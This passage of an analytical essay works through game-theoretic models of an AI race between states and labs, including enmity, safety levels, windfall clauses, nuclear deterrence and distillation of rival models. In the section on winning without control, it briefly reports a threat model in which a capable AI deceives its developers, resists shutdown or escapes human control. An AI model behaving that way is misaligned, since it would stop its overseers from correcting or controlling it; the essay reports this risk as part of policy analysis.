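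They concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this would make breaking the agreement more tempting. If defeat were worth 0.5, for instance, a state with a 74 percent chance of winning could expect 0.9 × (0.74 × 1.5 + 0.26 × 0.5), or about 1.12, from breaking it. In the domination example, a milder defeat instead makes A less willing to race, because A risks defeat there by holding back while B races. By contrast, a state in a working agreement risks defeat only by breaking it. Expecting a harsher defeat can therefore push a government towards racing or away from it, depending on whether it believes its rival is already racing.

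## Race models that put a number on rivalry

The game in the previous section used *k* to measure rivalry. Researchers who model AI races more often measure it by how bad it would be for a competitor if its rival won safely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) called this enmity, and several later models build on its model.

### Enmity as an accepted risk

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a catastrophe. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 in a catastrophe. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where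 a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe.

A team's enmity, *e*, equals the highest risk of catastrophe it would accept to beat a rival. Suppose the team can either win for certain, with a probability *p* of catastrophe, or let a rival win safely. Winning is worth 1 − *p* and conceding is worth 1 − *e*, so the team prefers to win as long as *p* is below *e*. With an enmity of 0.3, it would accept a risk of up to 30 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of when countries would choose a moratorium, values a safe defeat in the same way.

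A high enmity does not show that a team cares about relative gains. Suppose a safe winner gains 1 and the loser gains *V*. Under Grieco's formula, winning is worth 1 + *k*(1 − *V*) and losing is worth *V* − *k*(1 − *V*). If we rescale these values so that winning is worth 1 again,

*e* = (1 − *V*)(1 + 2*k*)/(1 + *k*(1 − *V*))

If the loser gains 0.8, enmity is 0.2 when *k* is 0 and 0.5 when *k* is 1. Enmity is also 0.5 when *k* is 0 and the loser gains only 0.5. The same enmity value can therefore describe either a country that would do well in second place but hate losing, or one that would do badly in second place.

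Enmity rises above 1 when *k* exceeds *V*/(1 − *V*), the same threshold above which a state refuses an unequal deal in Grieco's formula. Armstrong and colleagues noted that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory, but they left those cases out of their analysis.

### The leader's choice of safety

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. It overtakes if

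*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The chance of catastrophe can be greater than the enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0.5, neither team would run more than a 50 percent risk to beat a safe rival, but the race produces a risk of 60 percent. The leader gets 0.4 from winning and would prefer the 0.5 it would get if its rival won safely. But the teams choose at the same time, and the second team has cut its safety to about 0.2 to stay within reach of winning. If the leader took any more precautions, the second team would win with that low level of safety, and the leader would get only 0.1.

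This derivation uses only the second team's enmity. A leader that was 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 would cut its safety to 0.4 even if it didn't care who won, because it would rather win at that level than let the rival win with a safety of 0.2. So we can infer little from a leading country's haste about whether it minds being second.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

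Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means differences in capability matter more than the speed a team can gain by cutting safety. The table gives the chance of catastrophe when *µ* is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
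|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts back on safety if it is weak, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

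Extra teams usually increase the danger because they shrink the leader's average lead over its nearest rival, from a third of *µ* with two teams to a sixth with five. Snidal argues that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, but this is little reassurance if the additional states are racing too. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high. If *µ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

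The result about information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same payoffs for two states but adds luck. It finds that letting states see each other's capabilities makes a race less dangerous than letting each see only its own, unless small leads are very likely to decide the outcome. States compete less when they discover a wide gap but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close, and the second effect is larger only when small leads are that decisive. The paper quotes Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

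Luck also makes close races safer. In the original model, two exactly level teams would take no precautions. In the version with luck, each of two level states is tempted to give up a little safety alone, though neither gains if both do. The temptation balances the added danger at a safety level of 2/(*me*), again capped at 1, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race and *e* is the enmity. The table shows the result for an enmity of 0.5.

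| *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety of two level states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1 |
| 8 | 69% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.2 |

Two governments with the same enmity may therefore behave very differently depending on whether they think a small lead will settle the race.

### Giving away part of the prize

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize, and *d* measures how bad the teams consider a donation on the same scale as enmity, so a *d* of 0.2 means that a donated prize is worth 80 percent as much to a team as one it keeps. The clause multiplies enmity by

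(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*)

In the example where the leader has a lead of 0.2 and its rival's enmity is 0.5, enmity falls to 0.28 if every team pledges half the prize and *d* is 0.2. The leader then raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65, even though it has promised away half its winnings. A pledge of 65 percent would bring complete safety and a payoff of 0.87. Bova and colleagues found that teams are more willing to join such a clause when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from making it safer.

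The calculation assumes that the winner can divide the prize and will keep its word. A company can donate profits, but it is harder to see how a government would give away half of a decisive advantage. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### The rivalry coefficient

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put relative gains into a state's utility directly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) In their account of the AI arms race, each of two economies has a "security utility" of

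*U* = own AI capability − *ψ* × rival's AI capability

where *ψ*, the rivalry coefficient, is greater than zero. This is Grieco's formula on a different scale. Dividing (1 + *k*)*V* − *kW* by 1 + *k* leaves a state's choices unchanged and gives

*V* − [*k*/(1 + *k*)]*W*

So *ψ* = *k*/(1 + *k*). A *k* of 1 gives a *ψ* of one half, and a *k* of 2 gives two thirds. *ψ* stays below 1 however large *k* becomes. A state with a *ψ* above 1 would be more hostile than Grieco's formula allows, since it would rather both countries lost equal amounts of AI capability than neither lost any.

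This utility has no term for catastrophe. Catalini and colleagues explain in words that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) is only "prospective". They conclude that if safety slows capability growth, each state will reduce safety to the minimum.

That conclusion doesn't depend on rivalry. Even with a *ψ* of zero, a state's utility rises with its own capability and nothing in the formula gives it a reason to be careful, so it would cut safety to the minimum.

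The formula also does not produce the prisoner's dilemma that Catalini and colleagues describe. Suppose a careful country reaches a capability of 100 and a racing country reaches 110. If *ψ* is one half, each gets 50 when both are careful and 55 when both race, so both are better off when both race. Mutual racing leaves them worse off only if *ψ* is above 1 or if racing can cause a catastrophe.

Adding catastrophe makes *ψ* matter. If each racing country adds a risk *p*, as in the previous section's game, a country with a careful rival accepts a risk of up to

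10/(110 − 100*ψ*)

This is 9.1 percent when *ψ* is zero, 16.7 percent when it is one half and 23.1 percent when it is two thirds. With a *ψ* of one half, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 4.7 and 16.7 percent. Below that range, they do better if both race than if both are careful. Above it, each would be careful if it trusted the other to be careful too.

### The suicide region

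A race can also go ahead when the states themselves expect it to harm them. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), two states each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays an investment cost, *I*, and with probability *π* the AI is safe and brings a prize, *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

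Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so the same expected loss appears in both lines and cancels out when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however bad the catastrophe would be. But leading has a positive payoff only when *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

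For instance, suppose the investment is 10, the chance of safety is 80 percent and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200. A state would rather lead than follow if the prize exceeds 12.5, but it expects a net gain from leading only if the prize exceeds 62.5. With a prize of 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40, so each tries to deploy first. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 400 instead, states would race at an expected loss for any prize between 12.5 and 112.5.

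The size of the catastrophe cancels out because Tan compares deploying with waiting while the rival deploys the same dangerous technology. In the previous section's terms, a state that joins the race adds no risk of its own. If both states waited, each would get 0, which is better than losing 18. A state that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, which makes the game a stag hunt.

Tan answers that the race has already begun, so a state should assume its rival will accelerate. Tan notes that a 2025 RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modeled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan also contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where a larger catastrophe does make a first strike less attractive. But in the nuclear comparison, a country that waits keeps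 the peace and gets a payoff of about 0. If waiting had the same payoff in the AI race, the threshold for deploying AI would be 62.5 and would rise with the harm from a catastrophe. The suicide region therefore depends on how confident a government is that its rival will go ahead.

The trap becomes worse if each state believes it is the more careful one. Suppose A thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and B's only a 70 percent chance. A then believes that deploying first reduces everyone's risk by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 20 to A, more than the investment of 10, so A would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". It grows with the harm a catastrophe would do, so a frightening accident could speed up the race if each government took it as further proof that its rival must not deploy first.

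None of this requires a state to care about relative gains. Adding Grieco's *k* multiplies the difference between leading and following by 1 + 2*k*, which makes leading more attractive but doesn't change the prize at which it becomes better than following. But *k* can make leading better than holding back together. With a prize of 40, the leader finishes 22 ahead of the follower, so leading is worth −18 + 22*k*. Once *k* passes 0.82, this is above zero, so a state will deploy even if it is sure that its rival would wait, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If both states rush and each has an even chance of being first, each can expect to lose 29.

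Tan proposes sharing the prize. If the follower received 44 percent of it in this example, the suicide region would disappear, because coming second would no longer be so much worse than coming first.

### How far a prize alone can go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a prize contributes to the speed and risk of AI development. Three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe destroys what all of them stand to gain. No laboratory objects to a rival's success in itself. In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served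 their joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1 percent.

The laboratories go faster than they would under the rule because they compete for the prize and because each counts only its own share of the damage its speed might do. Removing the competition first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. That figure depends on the order of removal, because a laboratory that ignores most of the damage responds more strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead.

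These percentages are only as reliable as the scenario behind them. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the contest's sensitivity to speed so that the laboratories would race that fast. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it does not test whether real competition is that strong.

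But a prize does not always lead to racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can respond to the other. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's does, with *α* larger than *β*. The logarithm of profit has the same form as Catalini and colleagues' utility, with *β*/*α* in place of *ψ*.

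When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would want to change alone), but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risks both can be equilibria, and at high risks only restraint can. This contradicts Tan's claim that the size of the danger makes no difference. A firm that pauses in this model can expect its rival to pause too, whereas Tan's follower can only observe.

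Rivalry has an unexpected effect here. If both firms stay level, they do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing once the yearly rate of disaster from racing exceeds

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Suppose *g* is one half and *α* is 0.3. If *β* is 0.2, the firms are jointly better off holding back when the rate is above 5 percent. Raising *β* to 0.28 lowers that threshold to 1 percent, because the firms gain less by advancing together when each one's progress hurts the other more. Either firm might still be tempted to advance alone.

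Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), supposes instead that a firm that stops can never restart. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational, neither goes beyond the point at which the risk of disaster outweighs the gain from advancing while its rival stands still. With the profits just described, the race ends when the yearly rate of disaster reaches *α*, and *β* has no effect. But if the firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. If they have too little trust in each other's rationality, they always do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

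In all these models, competitors can race dangerously even if they care only about their own welfare. Concern about relative gains matters most when coming second would still leave a competitor well off. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *k* converted into enmity by the formula above, to show the chance of catastrophe when the leader is 0.05 ahead and a safe winner gains 1.

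| What the loser gains if the winner is safe | Second team's *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 65% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 82% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 90% | 93% |

If the loser would gain nearly as much as the winner, a race is safe when *k* is zero and very dangerous when *k* is 1. If losing would deprive a country of a fifth of what it could have won, the race is so dangerous even at a *k* of zero that a higher *k* adds little danger. To blame a race on concern for national standing, one would need to show that the runner-up had little else to fear.

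### Unequal rivals and the price of safety

Most of these models give the competitors the same preferences and similar prospects. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states where one starts with more technical knowledge. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better, and the more powerful versions are less safe. If enmity is moderate or the weaker state is far behind, the weaker state deploys a risky version only if it catches up, so the danger is greatest when the two are close. But if enmity is high and the weaker state is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to have a chance of winning, and the danger falls when it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a wider lead never makes the race more dangerous when teams can see each other's capabilities.

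Close competitors are not always the most reckless. Gan found that if every laboratory published its discoveries at once, all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, evenly matched teams cut safety because doing so can still win them the race. Gan concedes that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private.

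The price of safety matters as much as the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each unit of safety costs a team one unit of speed. If it costs *a* units instead, the second team needs to give up only Δ/*a* more safety than the leader to overtake it, and the leader's safety becomes

Δ/(*ae*)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, halving the amount by which safety slows development raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and halving enmity has the same effect. Safety methods that hardly slow development could therefore do as much good as a large improvement in relations between the two countries. The benefit is smaller if the loser's project can also cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety, because each state's own precautions then protect it less.

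Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer can increase the risk of catastrophe, because states may then deploy systems they would otherwise have left unused. Suppose a state with an enmity of 0.3 could win for certain by deploying a system that carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. It would rather let its rival win safely, so it doesn't deploy the system. If researchers reduce the system's risk to 25 percent, the state deploys it, and the actual risk rises from zero to 25 percent. Reducing the system's risk further, to 10 percent, would still leave the actual risk higher than before the research began. A state with an enmity of 0.5 would have deployed the system even at 40 percent, so every improvement would reduce the actual risk.

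## Whether a lead in AI can be turned into power over a rival

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says in *Two Loops* (2026) that the AI contest between the United States and China will affect the global balance of power for decades. On Powell's account, a rival's lead in AI is dangerous if it makes using or threatening force worthwhile. The lead has to last long enough to use and give the rival some way to harm or coerce others. If the leading country can't control the AI it has built, its victory may ruin both countries.

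### How long a lead lasts

A lead might last because AI can help researchers build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of research and could lead to what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organization, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. If AI made research ten times faster, a rival four months behind would be missing as much progress as laboratories now make in forty months.

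But rivals can copy. Suppose that each point of lead lets the leader gain another *a* points on its rival every year, because its better AI speeds up its research, while imitation takes back *d* points. A lead of *L* then changes by

(*a* − *d*)*L*

a year. If *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.8, a lead of 10 points falls to 7 after a year. If the leader hides its best systems and *d* falls to 0.3, the lead grows to 12. Faster research therefore isn't enough to make a lead last, especially as AI may speed up copying too.

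Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, averaging seven. It also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The lag was once much longer, up to five years according to DW.

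Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today (2026). A model can score within a few percent of the leader and still need months to match it, so this conflicts less with Epoch AI's figures than it seems to. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that Stanford had reported a gap of 1.7 percent in February 2025, down from 9.3 percent in January 2024. If these measures are comparable, the American lead shrank quickly until early 2025 and has changed little since.

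Abiri attributes the narrowing to how easily AI spreads. The price of running a model fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Companies publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers. Restrictions on chips also pushed Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million training a model that performed about as well as an American one that cost roughly $100 million, although its total development costs were probably much higher.

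America's lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models. Abiri cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. This has not put American models many years ahead, but it could matter more once AI does most of the research, because a country with ten times the computing power could run about ten times as many AI researchers. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, then announced tighter restrictions in November 2026. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls.

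### Learning from a rival's answers

Some of the copying is done through distillation, in which developers have a strong model answer questions or carry out tasks and then train a smaller model on the results. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

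American and Chinese AI labs borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

Distillation is more useful for staying close behind the leading country than for overtaking it. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on this method would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also works only while the follower can query the leader's model. A company that kept its best system for its own research would give up sales, but the system would be much harder to copy. Today's short lag is therefore a poor guide to how close followers would stay if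 laboratories used their most capable AI mainly to build more AI.

Slowing a few Chinese companies might not extend the American lead by much. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China, any of which might be the next to catch up.

### Nuclear weapons and decisive advantage

Even a lasting lead in AI is dangerous to a rival only if the leader can use it against that rival. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AI could change warfare more fundamentally than nuclear weapons did, because armies can use it for everything from logistics to autonomous weapons. CNAS wants the United States to seek "decisive technical superiority" over China. Some analysts think AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or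 help build a missile defense with no gaps, which would leave a nuclear-armed country unable to retaliate.

James Fearon argues that a state probably could not turn a lead in AI into power over a nuclear-armed rival, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. To escape that threat, an attacker would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or have a nearly perfect defense, and Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

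A simple calculation shows why it would be so hard to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Suppose state B has 200 of them, and state A has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 200 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

In the example of the disputed region, a country certain to win a war would gain 50. If it would lose 5,000 from nuclear retaliation, even the 2 percent chance of retaliation in the last row is an expected loss of 100. The expected loss from fighting is then too large for any lead to make an attack worthwhile. A also couldn't rehearse the whole attack, so it would have little reason to trust an estimate of 99.99 percent.

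The calculation understates the risk to B if A could exploit a single flaw to disable many weapons at once, for example through a cyberattack on B's command system. Fearon expects such damage to be temporary, so A would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow B's government before B recovered. B could also disconnect its systems from outside networks, use decoys, or hide weapons in A's territory in advance. Some of these precautions are dangerous, and Fearon concedes that a new arms race to restore deterrence could raise the risk of nuclear war.

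North Korea shows how little a larger population and more wealth can achieve against a nuclear-armed state. It has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States has been unable to invade it safely or force it to stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. The side that cares more about the dispute may win even if its army is weaker.

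Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than its lesser interests. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, for instance. But he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers overall, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. Powell's condition may therefore hold for only some disputes between the United States and China. Countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally have more reason to fear a rival's lead.

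Fearon's case is weaker for more powerful AI systems. He has no answer to a system that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers that fanciful. Rendall and colleagues reply that people trying to judge whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could defeat nuclear deterrence may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They are right that a threat can be real even if nobody can describe it, but such a threat is a poor reason to race. Fearon points out that if AI could do almost anything, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

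### Outgrowing a rival without war

A country might also leave its rivals behind without attacking anyone. Forethought has studied whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and the answer depends partly on whether growth settles at a faster rate or keeps accelerating.

Suppose A is always one year ahead of B. If both economies grow by a steady 30 percent a year, A's remains 1.3 times as large as B's. But suppose an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, because a larger economy can build more AI, which produces more growth. Its size is then proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of years until output would become infinite. When A has *T* years left, B has *T* + 1, so A is larger by a factor of

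(*T* + 1)/*T*

| A's remaining years, *T* | A's yearly growth rate at that moment | Size of A's economy relative to B's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1,000% | 11 |

If state A has a one-year lead over its rival B, that lead becomes far more valuable as growth accelerates. No real economy could keep accelerating indefinitely, because land, energy and materials are limited. Factories also take time to build, however good the AI that designs them. Once A slowed down as it approached these limits, B could catch up within about a year, unless A had used its lead to claim resources that B needed or to cut off B's supply of chips.

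An economy eleven times as large as B's would not let A invade a nuclear-armed B, but it could help A attract allies, withstand sanctions and outbid B for scarce materials. As Grieco objected to Powell, a partner's wealth can be a problem even without a threat of war. A government that valued national standing for its own sake would mind A's lead even if A never used it, and that motive has mattered before. CNAS notes that the moon landing brought the United States no direct military or economic benefit, but that the world took it as a sign of the American system's power.

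### Winning the race without controlling the AI

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence. A country could lose, the race could start a war, or the AI could escape human control. Winning removes only the first danger. Developers may fail to give an AI the goals they intend, and a sufficiently capable system might deceive them or resist being shut down. If that happens, finishing first gives neither country a decisive advantage.

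Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries should give up safety rules to win the AI race. That belief makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow development considerably, and finishing first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away. Even if each condition had an independent 60 percent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about 22 percent.

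Abiri's evidence is strongest on how quickly leads disappear. He also argues that rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. That may be true of clear rules on liability, but a rule that requires six months of testing before deployment could well delay deployment by six months. Governments would then have to judge whether the tests are worth the delay. Fast copying makes the delay less harmful, since a country that fell behind could copy the new leader, provided that leader was as open as American companies have been.

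People who favor racing can reasonably reply that a country with a large lead could give up part of it to make its AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024. A country seven months ahead could spend six months on extra tests and still finish first, while a country four months ahead could not. This is supported by Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

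Skipping tests to extend a lead gives up the safety that the lead was supposed to provide, and the lead won't grow if China skips its tests too. Rendall and colleagues add that the US government might not use its lead to improve safety, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could help someone seize power within the United States.

CNAS offers a different argument for racing. It considers China's weak safety culture probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI, and expects little from negotiations, so it thinks that outcompeting China may do more good than limited safety agreements. This is Tan's "saviour premium", the benefit of having the safer system come first, and it depends on the loser not deploying its own. If an American system had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and China deployed one with a 30 percent chance a few months later, the combined risk would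 be

1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%

The argument therefore works only if the winner can stop the loser, persuade it to wait, or help it make its system safer. Stopping a nuclear-armed loser by force requires the kind of decisive advantage that Fearon thinks is unlikely. Helping the loser requires no such advantage and may be in the winner's interest. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

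### Why a country that is behind might strike first

If a winner could stop its rival from developing AI, the rival would have a reason to act before that happened. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller examines preventive attacks, in which a country uses missiles, sabotage, cyberattacks or assassination to stop another from getting too far ahead. He stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than its actual capabilities.

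Suppose B has 50, and believes there is a probability *b* that A will soon be able to take 40 of it. B can attack A's AI program, which would remove the danger with probability *s* and cost B an amount *c*, including the expected harm from retaliation. B attacks if

40*bs* > *c*

Suppose *s* is one half. If B expects to lose 30 by launching a missile strike on A's data centers, it won't launch one even if it is certain that A will get a decisive advantage. If it expects to lose only 2 by launching a cyberattack, it will attack once *b* is above 10 percent. Nuclear weapons are therefore better at preventing open attacks than secret ones, which B may hope to deny. But A might find out who was responsible and retaliate, and the conflict could grow into one neither side would have chosen.

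The condition depends on what B believes, not on what A can actually do. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, American talk of an approaching decisive advantage could make China more willing to attack, and Chinese boasts could have the same effect on the United States. Rendall and colleagues see some reasons to doubt this. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that could see its rival's AI improving very quickly might be similarly alarmed.

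Mueller also suggests that China may not want to stop American progress. It could let the United States develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. A country that expects to catch up this way has little reason to attack. American restrictions that made copying impossible would lengthen the American lead, but would also give China more reason to fear it.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger is a long period in which countries can't tell how close their rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Speed could shorten the period in which a preventive attack looks useful and still raise the risk of catastrophe. It's also hard to see why countries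 would become more open while racing harder.

### Evidence that should change a state's mind

The chance that falling behind leads to domination is the product of three chances: that the rival's lead lasts, that a lasting lead allows coercion, and that the rival would coerce if it could. The table applies this to the earlier game in which domination is worth 40 and a country cares only about its own welfare. It assumes that the rival is already racing and that there is an even chance it would coerce if it could.

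| Chance that the lead lasts | Chance that a lasting lead allows coercion | Chance of domination | Added risk of catastrophe the country accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.1% |
| 90% | 20% | 9% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 80% | 36% | 28.4% |

If a lead in AI is unlikely to let a state coerce its rival, how long the lead lasts matters little. A government that believes this should therefore watch for signs that nuclear deterrence is failing at least as closely as it watches AI benchmark scores. Reliable tracking of submarines, successful tests of missile defenses against large attacks with decoys, or a break-in to a nuclear command system should worry it more. It should worry less if submarines stay hidden despite much better AI.

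If rivals were still only a few months behind the leader after AI had taken over most research, that would suggest that copying can keep up with compounding progress. A widening lag would be evidence against this, as would the discovery that a laboratory's private systems were years ahead of the ones it sold.

A state can't use an AI that nobody controls against its rival. Evidence that developers can't control their most capable systems should therefore make a government more afraid of the race and less afraid that a rival would dominate it by winning.

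## How players and governments behave when rivalry and AI safety conflict

The calculations of accepted risk assume that people race less when racing gets more dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this assumption in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by pairing 340 people online to play rival technology companies. Players took the unsafe option as often when the risk could reach 90 percent as when it could reach 60 percent.

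### A race between two players

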